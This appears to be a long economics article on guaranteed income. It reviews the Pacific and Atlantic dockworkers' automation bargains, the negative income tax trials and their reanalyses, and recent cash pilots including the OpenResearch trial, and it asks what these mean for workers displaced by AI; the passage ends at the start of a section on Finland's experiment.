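The Pacific coast guarantee has lasted more than half a century. The Pacific Maritime Association's March 2025 contract summary describes a guaranteed weekly income for registered workers who cannot get full-time work and meet certain conditions. In 2008, the union accepted the employers' right to automate whole terminals in return for better benefits. Both sides acknowledge in the contract that robots will displace longshore workers, and the union's members have a claim to maintenance and repair work on the new equipment. The guarantee has survived partly because employers have needed the union's agreement at every renewal.

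The association also cites a study, co-authored by Michael Nacht of the University of California, Berkeley, which found that paid hours at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach grew more than twice as much as at the ports' other terminals between 2015 and 2021. This is weak evidence that automation creates dock work, because the automated terminals may have drawn cargo away from the others.

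A different union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association, made a similar bargain in the 1960s. Its members at first rejected a contract in which employers offered a guaranteed annual income of $5,800, according to Time's *They'd Rather Strike Than Work*. Capital & Main reports that employment at the port of New York and New Jersey has fallen from 35,000 in the 1950s to about 3,500.

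The union has lately been less willing to trade. City Journal, a magazine critical of the union's stance, places union leader Harold Daggett in a long tradition of resisting change on the docks. In 2024 the union secured a wage deal that could cost employers $312 million in the first year and more than $1 billion in each of the last two, according to an estimate published by S&P Global. That November an executive told the Journal of Commerce (2024) that carriers would pay the higher wages but wanted productivity in return. The 1960 agreement had included both the payments to workers and the new work rules employers wanted.

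### Would workers facing AI have the same power?

Port employers paid because longshoremen could stop the ships and the new machines had to stand on docks where union members worked. Many people whose work AI can do lack this leverage. If a company's translators go on strike, it can send their work to software running in another state, and the strike gives it a reason to do so sooner. Even if the translators win, a new firm with hardly any staff can undercut their employer and take its customers. Longshoremen faced a milder version of this problem when shippers sent cargo through Canada.

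Some workers would have more leverage. Firms may need people to check an AI system's output, handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility for the result. Professions that control licences, such as medicine and law, could try to keep software out, much as the ILWU controlled access to the docks. But this power weakens as the systems improve and the rules change, so these workers would do best to bargain early, even though nobody would yet know how much the machines will save. The longshoremen bargained early in 1960 and settled for too little. Taking a percentage of the savings, as workers did at Kaiser, would reduce that risk if both sides could agree on how to measure the savings.

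Contracts would do least for people trying to start a career, the group that AI may already be affecting. Like the men the ports never hired, they cannot strike or give up a work rule for money, so they would need a claim on the gains that did not depend on having a job.

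## The negative income tax trials and their first results

Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States and Canada paid thousands of low-income families a guaranteed income to find out how much less they would work. Unlike the dockworkers' guarantee, the payments did not require anyone to have a job or be available for one.

The American trials grew out of a failed proposal. In 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal anti-poverty agency, asked Johnson to adopt a $4.7 billion income guarantee. According to GAO's *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, the plan was hindered by the rising cost of the Vietnam War and fears that many people would stop working. The agency decided to measure the effect of a guarantee on work. *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Levine, Watts and colleagues, 2005) recounts that the agency's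 head of congressional relations predicted "an experiment on how to kill a program on the Hill". The researchers started with working couples because critics feared that a guarantee would make workers idle.

### The five trials

The American trials had cost about $110 million by September 1980, of which 28% went to families and the rest to administration and research. The table also includes the Canadian trial in Manitoba, with details from Widerquist, who studies basic income experiments.

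| Trial | Dates | Families | Who could join | Guarantee | Benefit-reduction rate | Length of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | Urban couples with incomes up to 150% of the poverty line | 50%, 75%, 100% or 125% of the poverty line | 30%, 50% or 70% | 3 years |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | Rural families, mostly couples, with incomes up to 150% of the poverty line | 50%, 75% or 100% of the poverty line | 30%, 50% or 70% | 3 years |
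| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,799 | Black families, 59% with a single parent, mostly with incomes below 240% of the poverty line | 77% or 101% of the poverty line | 40% or 60% | 3 years |
| Seattle–Denver | 1971–82 | 4,800 | Couples with incomes below $13,000 and single parents below $11,000 | About 90%, 116% or 135% of the poverty line | 50% or 70%, or a rate that began at 70% or 80% and fell as income rose | 3 years for 71% of families, 5 for 25%, 20 for 4% (ended early) |
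| Manitoba | 1975–78 | 1,300 | Families with a head under 58 and income below C$13,000 for a family of four | C$3,800, C$4,800 or C$5,800 | 35%, 50% or 75% | About 3 years |

The American counts include the comparison families, who made up 40% to 54% of each sample. Manitoba's trial also had an unusual site, the town of Dauphin, where every resident could apply.

### Why families faced different rules

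The researchers varied the guarantee and the benefit-reduction rate across plans because a trial of a single plan would have shown little about any other. They hoped to separate the income effect from the substitution effect, and then to predict the results of plans they had not tried.

Suppose three similar families each earn $4,000 a year when the trial starts:

| | Guarantee | Rate | Payment | Kept from each extra dollar |
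|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | $6,000 | 50% | $4,000 | 50 cents |
| Family B | $7,000 | 50% | $5,000 | 50 cents |
| Family C | $6,800 | 70% | $4,000 | 30 cents |

Family B gains as much as Family A from an extra hour of work but is $1,000 richer. If it works less than Family A, the cause is the income effect. Family C has the same income as Family A at its current hours but gains less from each hour, so if it works less than Family A, the cause is the substitution effect. The researchers did not have families matched this neatly, so they estimated both effects statistically from all the plans together.

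Moffitt averaged the trials' results and found that raising the guarantee by $20 a week, in 1977 dollars, reduced weekly work by 0.4 hours for husbands, 0.8 for wives and 1.8 for single mothers. Raising the tax rate by ten percentage points reduced weekly work by 0.3 hours for husbands and 1.2 for wives, but increased it by half an hour for single mothers. The usual explanation is that single mothers worked more to make up for the lost income.

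The way the researchers assigned families makes these estimates less reliable. They grouped families by previous income and drew lots within each group, but the odds differed between groups. To save money, they tended to put the poorest families on the least generous plans and better-off families, who would draw smaller payments, on the most generous ones. In Seattle and Denver, among husbands whose plans had a 50% rate, those with the lowest guarantee oddly cut their earnings by $962 in the third year, and those with the highest by only $592. But 96% of the men with the lowest guarantee had started with incomes below $7,000, compared with 26% of the men with the highest. *The Work Response*, Burtless's 1986 survey of the American trials, recalculated the figures as if both groups had started with the same mix of incomes. The low guarantee then raised earnings by $753 and the high one cut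 them by $1,994. Theory would suggest a larger cut under the higher guarantee, but both estimates were very imprecise.

Orley Ashenfelter, an economist who commented on the survey, doubted that the trials had separated the two effects. He noted that simple comparisons in the final Seattle–Denver report showed no clear link between how much less people worked and either their rate or their guarantee. He suspected that the published estimates mostly reflected what economists had already believed. Many participants also didn't know the terms of their plans. According to the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *The Rural Income Maintenance Experiment* (1976), only about half of the rural families understood their guarantee, rate and break-even income, even after careful instruction. The overall fall in work is therefore better established than its division into the two effects.

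### How much less people worked

Burtless gathered the differences in annual hours between families offered payments and comparison families:

| Trial | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −21 (−1.2%) | −56 (−24.6%) | None enrolled |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | −56 (−2.8%) | −178 (−27.9%) | Too few to analyse |
| Gary | −114 (−6.5%) | +14 (+5.0%) | −112 (−30.0%) |
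| Seattle–Denver | −164 (−8.8%) | −128 (−17.9%) | −144 (−14.0%) |
| **Average, weighted by sample size** | **−119 (−7%)** | **−93 (−17%)** | **−133 (−17%)** |

At 40 hours a week, the average reductions equal about three weeks of full-time work a year for husbands, a little over two for wives and a little over three for single mothers. The percentages for wives look large partly because few wives had much paid work to give up. Comparison wives in New Jersey worked roughly 230 hours a year, so a fall of a quarter was about one hour a week. Single mothers in the comparison groups could already claim welfare, so the reduction for single mothers is relative to the existing system.

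Seattle–Denver accounts for 56% of the weight in the averages for couples and 66% in the average for single mothers. Its plans were the most generous, with an average guarantee of about 115% of the poverty line. At the time of the survey, welfare and food stamps together paid at most 73% of the poverty line in the typical state. The averages therefore poorly predict the effects of a modest national plan.

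Manitoba's results came much later, because the Canadian government cancelled the project before anyone had analysed the data. In 1993 the economists Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson estimated that husbands worked 17 fewer hours a year (1%) and wives 15 fewer (3%). The figure for single mothers is less certain. Widerquist lists it as 133 hours (17%) and gives 79 hours (7%) as Burtless's American average. But 133 hours and 17% are Burtless's own figures, so the two entries were probably swapped, which would make the Manitoba reduction 79 hours (7%).

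Teenagers and other dependants worked less too. In the rural trial their paid hours fell by 46% on average, although the result was statistically significant only for white families in North Carolina. Much of that time seems to have gone into education. Munnell reports in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* that increased school attendance almost completely offset the fall in young people's work across the trials.

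### Leaving work, or taking longer to return

An average fall of 7% in hours worked could mean that one worker in fourteen stopped working altogether, that everyone spent an extra three and a half weeks a year between jobs, or that everyone went home half an hour early each day.

No single breakdown covers all the trials, but in Gary and Seattle–Denver most of the fall in hours worked came from people keeping jobs for less time and going longer without one. People with jobs cut their weekly hours only a little. Moffitt found that most men did not respond, and that those who did most often took longer between jobs. Few employers would have let a man work 37 hours instead of 40, so taking time off between jobs was often the easiest way to work less.

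In the rural trial, the share of wives with any paid work in a given quarter fell by 28%, while the share of husbands with work fell by only 1%. Wives' hours fell by 27%, about the same as the fall in the share working, so nearly all of their response came from not working. In New Jersey, the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare attributed the husbands' response entirely to shorter hours, including less overtime for some, and found no sign of men quitting to live on the payments.

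The Gary trial is the closest parallel to a wave of displacement by AI. Steel mills laid off many workers early in the trial. As local unemployment fell again, families with and without the guarantee went back to work, but those with it did so more slowly, probably because they were using it as unemployment insurance. The extra time could help someone find a better job, although the trials showed no rise in earnings while they ran.

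### Why part of each payment replaced earnings

Even a modest fall in work can use up much of a payment. In Seattle and Denver, couples offered the plans received about $2,700 a year more in payments than comparison couples did. Husbands' earnings fell by $1,070 and wives' by $710, or nearly $1,800 together (in 1985 dollars). Since the average benefit-reduction rate was about 50%, those lost earnings raised the payments by $900. Had nobody changed how much they worked, the payments would have been only $1,800:

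| | If work had not changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payments | $1,800 | $2,700 |
| Change in earnings | $0 | −$1,800 |
| **Change in family income** | **+$1,800** | **+$900** |

So the government spent $3 to raise a couple's income by $1. The true gain was slightly more than $900, because the couple would have paid some tax on the lost earnings. Single mothers' earnings fell by only 39% of their average payment, so each dollar paid to them raised their incomes by more. The families also gained time, which they evidently valued, but a programme meant to reduce poverty has to raise incomes as well.

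The economist Robert Hall, another commentator on the survey, objected to measuring lost earnings against the cost of the payments. A transfer moves money between people without using up goods or services, and its net cost can be small even when the plan affects many workers. He preferred to compare lost earnings with total earnings. The Seattle–Denver couples' lost earnings equaled two-thirds of their payments but about 9% of their total earnings. Hall's measure is useful for estimating how much less the economy would produce, and Burtless's for judging what taxpayers would get for their money if the aim was to raise poor couples' incomes.

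Raising the benefit-reduction rate can reduce the total loss of work, even as the average reduction among recipients grows. Burtless reports a simulation of a national plan, based on the Seattle–Denver results, with a guarantee at the poverty line. Couples on the plan worked 10% less with a 50% rate and 21% less with a 70% rate. Across all couples, however, work fell by 3.5% at the lower rate and 1.5% at the higher one, because the higher rate lowered the break-even income and so cut the share of couples receiving payments from 39% to 15%. The extra cost of covering couples also fell, from about $52 billion a year to $20 billion. The simulation left out the taxes that would pay for the plan and any effect of those taxes on work.

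### Weaknesses known by 1986

The researchers knew that running the trial for only three years could bias the results, but not in which direction. A temporary payment adds less to a family's wealth than a permanent one, so it should reduce work less. But people lost less income by taking time off during the trial than they would afterward, which gave them a reason to take it while they could. Harold Watts, one of the designers, compared this to stocking up on laundry soap during a sale.

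The Seattle–Denver trial could test whether the length of payments mattered because some families were paid for three years and others for five. In the five-year group, hours worked fell by as much as 13% for husbands, 27% for wives and 32% for single mothers. In the three-year group, the falls in the second year were 7%, 14% and 13%. Part of the gap arose because people took time to adjust, but husbands and wives in the five-year group cut their hours more even at the same point in the trial. Burtless judged that the trials understated the long-run effect of a modest permanent plan by at most a third.

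Under-reporting had the opposite effect, making the fall in work look larger than it was. Families on a plan received more if they hid some of their earnings, while comparison families had no such incentive. When researchers in Gary checked the answers against official records, the 28% fall in single mothers' work that Moffitt had calculated shrank to about 9%. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings almost disappeared, while the results for husbands and single mothers changed little. If the wives had in fact earned the missing $710, the average couple gained about $1,600 rather than $900.

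Burtless pointed out that hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as lost earnings. Ashenfelter replied that a national programme could calculate payments from official earnings records, which would make wages harder to hide. But those records could be as much as 18 months out of date, too old for calculating monthly payments, and would help little with the self-employed. Farmers in the rural trial under-reported so much income and wealth that the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare expected the under-reporting to affect costs far more than any change in their work.

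The analyses also left out many families. Of the 1,357 in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, researchers lost 269 for reasons such as moving away or refusing interviews. They excluded another 254 because the couple had separated and 141 because they had joined after the start. GAO noted that the results therefore rested on 693 families, about half the total. Gary's sample shrank from 1,799 families to 967. Such losses can bias the results. If families who earned too much to receive a payment were the most likely to leave the treatment group, those who stayed would seem to work less even if the payments had no effect on work. The rural trial lost fewer than 10% of its families, but its main results for wage earners came from only 264 of them.

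The income limits excluded most couples with two steady wages from the New Jersey and rural trials, so the samples contained unusually few working wives, and a handful of women could swing the results. The limits also excluded most families who earned slightly too much for a payment but might have worked less to qualify. Because the trials concentrated on people for whom the payments were large compared with their wages, the percentages they reported should not be applied to the whole workforce, most of whom would receive no payment under an NIT.

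Despite these faults, the trials improved on earlier studies, which had compared people on different wages. Those studies implied that a 10% cut in a man's take-home wage would reduce his hours by about 2.8% if other income made up the loss. The trials implied a reduction of about 0.9%. Hall thought the earlier figure was too high because men who like to work also tend to earn more, so part of the apparent response to wages reflected how much the men liked to work.

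### A small fall or a large one?

The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) presented two opposite conclusions drawn from the New Jersey data. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had called the fall in work "generally quite small", while a reanalysis by the economist John Cogan found a "large" withdrawal from work among white husbands. Cogan later published the reanalysis as *Labor supply and negative income taxation* (1983).

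Part of the disagreement comes from which husbands are counted. White husbands offered payments worked 99 hours a year less than their comparison group, a fall of 5.6%. Hispanic husbands worked 10 hours less, and Black husbands worked 36 hours more. Averaging all three gives the fall of 21 hours, or 1.2%. No one had predicted that a guarantee would make Black husbands work more, and Moffitt attributed the differences between racial groups to chance. If he was right, the figure for white husbands alone deserves no special weight, and neither does the overall average, because it depends so much on an unexplained rise.

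The 99-hour fall is also an average across everyone offered a plan, including families who earned too much to receive a payment. If those families made up half the group and didn't change their hours, the average fall among those who were paid would be 198 hours. A voter interested in how the payments affect recipients may care more about the average for recipients alone.

The department also judged the result against the fear that people would stop working altogether, and almost any of these figures was small by that standard. In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) used data that nobody had used before and estimated far larger falls in work in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba than economists had come to accept.

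## What later reanalysis changed about the trials

By about 2020, economists who reviewed the trials usually concluded that a guaranteed income reduced work only slightly, often by too little to distinguish from chance. Popular articles often cited the tiny drops in work in Manitoba. Riddell and Riddell reexamined the evidence for two-parent families. They tested whether each trial had assigned families to groups at random, and they added back hundreds of households that earlier researchers had left out.

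### Which trials were properly random

A balance test checks whether a lottery assigned families at random. If it did, families who received the offer and those who did not should have had similar earnings, employment rates and rates of welfare receipt before the first payment. Small gaps can arise by chance, but a gap that chance would rarely produce suggests that something else also affected who received the offer. Because the odds of an offer differed between groups of families, Riddell and Riddell compared families only within the groups where the draw took place.

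The reanalysis made twelve comparisons between the payment and control groups in each trial, using data from before the payments began. At the loosest significance threshold, 10 percent, about one comparison per trial should show a significant difference by chance, even with proper random assignment. Denver and New Jersey had one each and Manitoba had none, but Gary had three and Seattle had five. In Gary, men in the payment group were six percentage points more likely to have had a job before the trial than men in the control group. In Seattle, the payment group already earned less and claimed welfare more often.

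*The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017), a study of what later became of the families, found the same problem in Seattle. Before the trial, adults in the payment group had earned about $1,400 a year less than similar adults in the comparison group, at a time when average earnings were about $15,000 (in 2013 dollars).

The likely cause is the timing of enrolment. Seattle's whole comparison group entered in December 1970, but half the payment group entered between August and October 1971, after the near-collapse of Boeing had pushed local unemployment to 14%. The recession of 1971 could have changed which families were still in the city, eligible and keen to join. It cannot have lowered the earnings that Price and Song compared, because those dated from January to September 1970. Gary had a similar problem when its steel mills began mass layoffs in June 1971.

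Riddell and Riddell exclude both cities. This makes little difference to the results for couples, since the Seattle–Denver trial's final report had found similar falls in work in its two cities. Excluding Gary matters more for anyone thinking about AI, because the Gary trial's evidence on laid-off steelworkers is no longer reliable.

### Missing families in New Jersey, phantom families in Manitoba

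The original New Jersey analysis left out about half the families and used only the middle two years of the three-year experiment. When Riddell and Riddell added the missing data, including couples who separated and families who left early, the estimated fall in women's work grew from 56 to 86 hours a year. The old figure was already a quarter of the women's hours, so the larger sample mainly made a doubtful result clear.

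The New Jersey trial still has weaknesses. Men who dropped out had worked less before it began, which could distort the results for men. The state also began offering welfare to two-parent families in January 1969, a few months after the first payments. This may have led some comparison families to work less, which would hide part of the guarantee's effect.

The Manitoba trial had worse problems. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce Hum and Simpson's estimates for couples, which are the only ones published and whose data and code are unavailable. Hum and Simpson reported 348 comparison couples, but the surviving data file has only 181. The file also includes 195 couples whom the organisers screened but never enrolled, and it records their hours as zero instead of missing. An analyst could easily mistake them for comparison couples in which nobody worked, which would lower the comparison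 group's average hours and hide a fall in work among families with the guarantee.

This explanation fits the number of couples better than it fits the results. Comparison husbands worked about 1,480 hours a year. Adding 167 men with no hours to a group of 181 would cut the average to about 770, and men with the guarantee would then appear to work nearly 600 hours more. Hum and Simpson reported that the men with the guarantee worked 17 hours less. If Hum and Simpson did make this error, something else must have offset it. They also counted single men with husbands, so their figure is hard to compare with the American ones.

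To find out which count was right, Riddell and Riddell checked the data file against the paper records in a Winnipeg archive. They found fewer than 20 mismatched households, so it is unlikely that more than 150 comparison couples had simply gone missing. They also digitised the records of 315 other couples, which raised the sample from 506 to 821. The old file alone, properly handled, gives almost the same result for women. For men it gives a smaller fall of 90 hours a year, which could be due to chance.

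### How much the estimates changed

These are the new intention-to-treat estimates:

| Trial | Women's hours per year | Women's employment | Men's hours per year | Men's employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −101 (−21%) | −22% | −173 (−10%) | −6% |
| Manitoba (Winnipeg) | −144 (−26%) | −17% | −123 (−8%) | −5% |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −86 (−36%) | −32% | −35 (−2%), not significant | No clear change |
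| Pennsylvania site only | −70 (−33%) | −32% | −164 (−9%) | −6% |

The percentage declines in women's employment vary considerably between trials, mostly because employment rates without the guarantee also varied. Only 15% of women in New Jersey's comparison group had a job at any given time, against 29% in Denver and 41% in Manitoba. The absolute declines were similar, with five to seven fewer women in work for every 100 offered a guarantee.

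These results rule out the idea that a guarantee had no measurable effect outside Seattle and Denver. They cast less doubt on the older average reductions in Burtless's 1986 survey, which were 119 hours a year for husbands and 93 for wives. Manitoba, which used to look like an exception, now looks like the other trials. Some of the apparent increase in the effect also comes from using a different base for the percentages. Riddell and Riddell note that the figure most often quoted for Seattle–Denver women, 14%, comes from the same fall of 101 hours that they report as 21% for Denver. The earlier calculation divided it by a higher estimate of how much women normally worked.

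The new estimates still rely on what families told interviewers, so under-reporting can distort them. Price and Song estimate that earnings in Seattle and Denver fell by $1,600 a year per adult during the trial, or by $1,000 after correcting for under-reporting. The same correction raises the estimated gain in a family's after-tax income from $640 to $2,000 a year. If families in New Jersey and Manitoba under-reported similarly, the true fall in work there was smaller than the table shows.

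### Single mothers who worked more

An income guarantee can also increase work if it replaces a program that discourages work more. In Manitoba, a mother on welfare lost about a dollar of benefits for each dollar she earned above a small allowance. Under a guarantee with a 50% benefit-reduction rate, she could keep half of each dollar.

Riddell and Riddell looked for this effect among single mothers in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2021), later published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* (2024). In Manitoba, those offered the guarantee were 14 percentage points more likely to have a job and worked 210 more hours a year, a rise of about 34%. In Denver, mothers who had been on welfare increased their hours by about 35%, while those who had been working cut theirs by about 10%. The second group was larger, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

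Random assignment had also failed for single mothers in Seattle and Gary. After adjusting for pre-existing differences between the groups, Riddell and Riddell found no effect in either city. Burtless's average fall of 17% for single mothers came entirely from Gary, Seattle and Denver, so little evidence now supports it. For this group, the response depended on whether the guarantee replaced welfare or topped up a wage.

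### Happiness and marriage

The Manitoba archive also held previously unanalysed answers about home life. Interviewers had asked couples about their marriages at enrolment and again about two years later. At enrolment, around 87% of comparison women were happy with their marriage, as were a similar share of women in the payment group. Two years later, the comparison figure had dropped to 75%, but the figure was 12 percentage points higher among women with the guarantee. The payments seem to have prevented a decline more than they improved good marriages. Only about 500 of the 821 women answered the later question, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

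Women with the guarantee were also more satisfied with their husbands' help around the house (by 16 points, from 57%) and went to church more often. Men's marital satisfaction rose by 7 points. General happiness rose by about 5 points for both men and women. Riddell and Riddell suggest that families used some of the time freed from paid work for things they valued at home. This means lost earnings overstate what the families gave up, though the cost to taxpayers is no lower.

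These answers seem to conflict with the most notorious result of the American trials. In 1983 the sociologists Lyle Groeneveld, Nancy Tuma and Michael Hannan reported that payments in Seattle and Denver had made Black and white couples about 40% more likely to split up, though they found no significant effect among Hispanic couples. The result was plausible because both partners could claim a guarantee after separating, which made leaving more affordable. The finding helped turn Congress against income guarantees.

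Economists and sociologists argued about it for years. Michael Keeley used a different method in 1987 and also found a sizeable increase. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data in 1990 and questioned the result, and Hannan and Tuma replied. The dispute was partly about how to count couples who separated and then got back together, as many did.

All of these researchers had combined the two cities. Riddell and Riddell separated them and counted any split during the trial:

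| Trial | Comparison couples who split | Change with a guarantee | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 21% | +6.8 points | +1.7 to +11.9 |
| Denver | 27% | +1.5 points | −3.4 to +6.4 |
| Manitoba | 25% | −1.6 points | −6.7 to +3.5 |

The only clear increase is in Seattle, where the payment group was already poorer and might have separated more often anyway. That is a good reason to stop citing the 40% figure, but it doesn't prove that a guarantee has no effect on marriage. Denver's range includes a moderate increase, and the gap between the two cities is small enough that it could be chance. Denver's average also includes Hispanic couples, so it could hide a larger effect among other couples. The combined estimate for Denver and Manitoba is almost exactly zero, plus or minus about 3.5 points.

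### Four decades later

The original researchers stopped collecting data in the 1970s. Price and Song later traced the Seattle and Denver families through Social Security records. The surviving trial data contained no names, so they matched families by their children's birthdays. Very few mothers have three sons born on the same three dates, so a matching set of birth records usually identifies the family. The method works only for families with at least two children, and it found 45% of the parents and 59% of the children. About 5% of the matched parents are probably the wrong people.

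Parents who had been offered payments for three or five years earned about $1,800 (7.4%) a year less afterwards than comparison parents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly $200 to $3,400. In the two years after the three-year payments ended, the groups earned similar amounts. Most of the gap opened between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests that those offered payments stopped working earlier.

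They were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, from a base of 32%, but not significantly more likely to receive them or to have died. Many of the extra applicants probably wanted to leave work but were not disabled enough to qualify. The effect on applications was larger among those who had received payments for five years, which suggests that permanent schemes could increase applications further.

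A few years of cash payments reduced parents' earnings decades later, and the loss was too large to be explained mainly by parents saving the money and retiring earlier. Price and Song discounted future amounts by 3% a year and still found that parents lost $2.40 in later earnings for each extra dollar of benefits. A loss that large would have left parents poorer overall, which people who retire on their savings don't usually choose.

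Another possibility is that time out of work led to worse jobs. The abstract of a later version, Price and Song's *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018), suggests that occupational changes may be responsible. Price and Song's *Online Appendix for “The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance”* (2025) gives some support for this. After the three-year payments ended, former recipients held jobs that required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language than the comparison group's did. The appendix shows little sign that the payments weakened people's commitment to work. Men in the payment group were, if anything, more likely to agree that a man who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect.

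Price and Song found no significant difference in the children's adult earnings, employment or disability claims, and could rule out a change in earnings of more than about $1,500 a year in either direction. This is evidence against both the fear that children learn to depend on benefits when their parents have a guaranteed income and the hope that the income lifts them out of poverty.

Seattle's faulty lottery also affects this study. Price and Song adjusted for what participants earned before the trial and repeated the analysis with Denver alone, which gave similar but less precise results. *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published the final article in 2026, according to EconPapers.

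### Applying the results now

Wives' work has changed most since the 1970s. Far more of them now have jobs, and their hours respond less to changes in pay and other income, so it is risky to apply the old percentages today. If a wife who now works 1,500 hours a year responded like the average woman in Denver, she might cut the same 101 hours, which is 7% of her total, or the same 21%, which is 315 hours. The trials don't show which is right, but the smaller cut seems more likely for someone with a steady job. Riddell and Riddell add that subsidised child care is now easier to find, which may also reduce the response. But they cite Canadian evidence that married women who work the fewest hours still respond strongly to pay, and an income-tested guarantee would probably reach many of them.

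Men's behaviour has changed less, so a fall of 5% to 10% among low-income husbands is a more reasonable starting estimate for a similar scheme today.

The trials are also a poor guide to how people would respond to a dividend they keep however much they earn, because no trial tested a benefit-reduction rate near zero. In Seattle and Denver the rates ran from 50% to 80%, while comparison families without benefits usually faced tax rates of 20% to 35%. Price and Song found no sign that families with higher rates had worse long-term outcomes, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how people would behave with no reduction.

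## Recent cash pilots in rich countries

Since 2017, researchers in several rich countries have tested cash payments that do not shrink when the recipient earns more. When such a payment comes on top of other income, it has an income effect but, unlike a negative income tax (NIT), no substitution effect.

The most thorough of these trials ran in Illinois and Texas from 2020 to 2023 and grew partly out of worries about machines taking jobs. In 2016 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, suggested that technology might displace so many workers that the country would need a universal basic income, and he wanted someone to test the idea on a small scale first. He later helped fund the trial, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026). OpenResearch, a nonprofit research organisation, studied it with university economists.

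### How the OpenResearch trial worked

The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Chicago and Dallas. Their household incomes were at most three times the poverty line and averaged about $29,900 a year. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 $50 a month. The smaller payment gave the comparison group a reason to stay in touch.

The organisers tried to ensure that the money would add to participants' other support. They excluded people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the payments could have made them ineligible for that help. Illinois passed a law protecting participants' food stamps, child care assistance and several other benefits, while Texas protected fewer.

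The data were much better than in the 1970s. In the last main survey, 96% of participants responded. For nearly two-thirds of them, the researchers also had earnings records that employers had filed with the state, which recipients could not misreport. Participants used a phone app to record how they spent randomly chosen days.

### How much less recipients worked

The results come from Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, which they last revised in January 2026:

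| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's income, without the payments | $33,500 a year | −$1,800 (5%) |
| Household's income, without the payments | $48,200 a year | −$3,200 (7%) |
| Participant has a job | 63% | −4.1 percentage points |
| Participant's working hours | 30.3 a week | −1.3 |
| Participant's and partner's hours together | 40.7 a week | −2.5 |

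Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. Each extra dollar reduced the recipient's other income by 16 cents ($1,800 ÷ $11,400) and the household's by 28 cents ($3,200 ÷ $11,400). The household figure better reflects the total effect because partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did.

The income figures are less exact than they look. When asked for a single total, recipients reported incomes $2,400 lower than the comparison group did. When asked about each source separately, the gap was $1,400. The $1,800 estimate combines wages, taken from employers' records where possible, with survey answers about other income. Most of that estimate is a $1,600 fall in wages, which has a 95% range from a fall of about $3,400 to a very small rise. Vivalt and colleagues put the fall in income at $1,500 in the first version of their paper.

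The household's loss is more certain. The estimate from survey answers was $4,300, with a range of roughly $2,400 to $6,300. The researchers scaled it down to $3,200 because questions that asked for a single total seemed to exaggerate the loss.

The estimated effect on employment also depends on the data source. It was 2.3 points in the surveys and 6.6 points in the employers' records, which miss some contract and gig work. The 4.1-point estimate combines the two.

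The payments did not lead to a mass exit from work. The trial started during the pandemic, when 58% of recipients and 59% of the comparison group had jobs. By the end, those rates had risen to 72% and 74%, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. In the third year, recipients' household income was about $57,700 including the payments, compared with $51,600 for the comparison group.

As in the 1970s trials, people mostly worked less by spending more time without a job. Few gave up a second job or shortened their week. The average spell out of work lasted 7.8 months in the comparison group, and the payments lengthened it by 0.8 months. The gap in employment and earnings between recipients and the comparison group grew over the second and third years, then seemed to narrow as the payments neared their end and recipients looked harder for work. In records from after the trial, the remaining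 gap was small enough to be due to chance.

### What they did with the time and money

Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. The diaries rule out all but tiny increases in time spent on child care, exercise or self-improvement. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) likewise found little change in how couples divided the work at home.

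Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in recipients' job quality during the trial, although supporters of basic income often hope that cash will let people hold out for a better job. The study used 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment by the boss. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower among recipients, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more likely to be looking for work, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months, from an average of 5.5, possibly because they were choosier.

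There was no clear effect on education either. People in their twenties seemed to study a little more, while those in their thirties, if anything, studied slightly less. Recipients became more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but they were not detectably more likely to start one.

In the first year, recipients reported greater life satisfaction and more positive feelings than the comparison group. By the second year the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero, and by the end it was slightly negative but still within the range of chance. Mental health, stress and food security followed a similar path. A one-year pilot would have found the early gains but missed that they faded.

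Recipients saved almost none of the money. They reported spending $284 a month more than the comparison group, or 30 cents of each extra dollar they received, and another 28 cents replaced lost earnings. Their net worth fell by about 2 cents per dollar. That leaves 44 cents unexplained, and the researchers think people spent most of it without reporting it. Surveys commonly miss spending, and the main American spending survey captures only about 73% of the spending recorded in the national accounts.

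The recipients behind these averages made very different choices. OpenResearch describes one father who halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son, and another man who had been working 72 hours a week and took a break to play video games. A woman used the money to take a low-paid job with good prospects, and two years later she was earning nearly six figures.

### Finland: a larger reward for taking a job

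In 2017 and 2018, the Finnish government replaced the minimum unemployment benefit with a tax-free €560 a month for 2,000 randomly chosen recipients. Participation was compulsory. The government had also wanted to include people with jobs, but the tax authority said there was too little time to change the tax rules.

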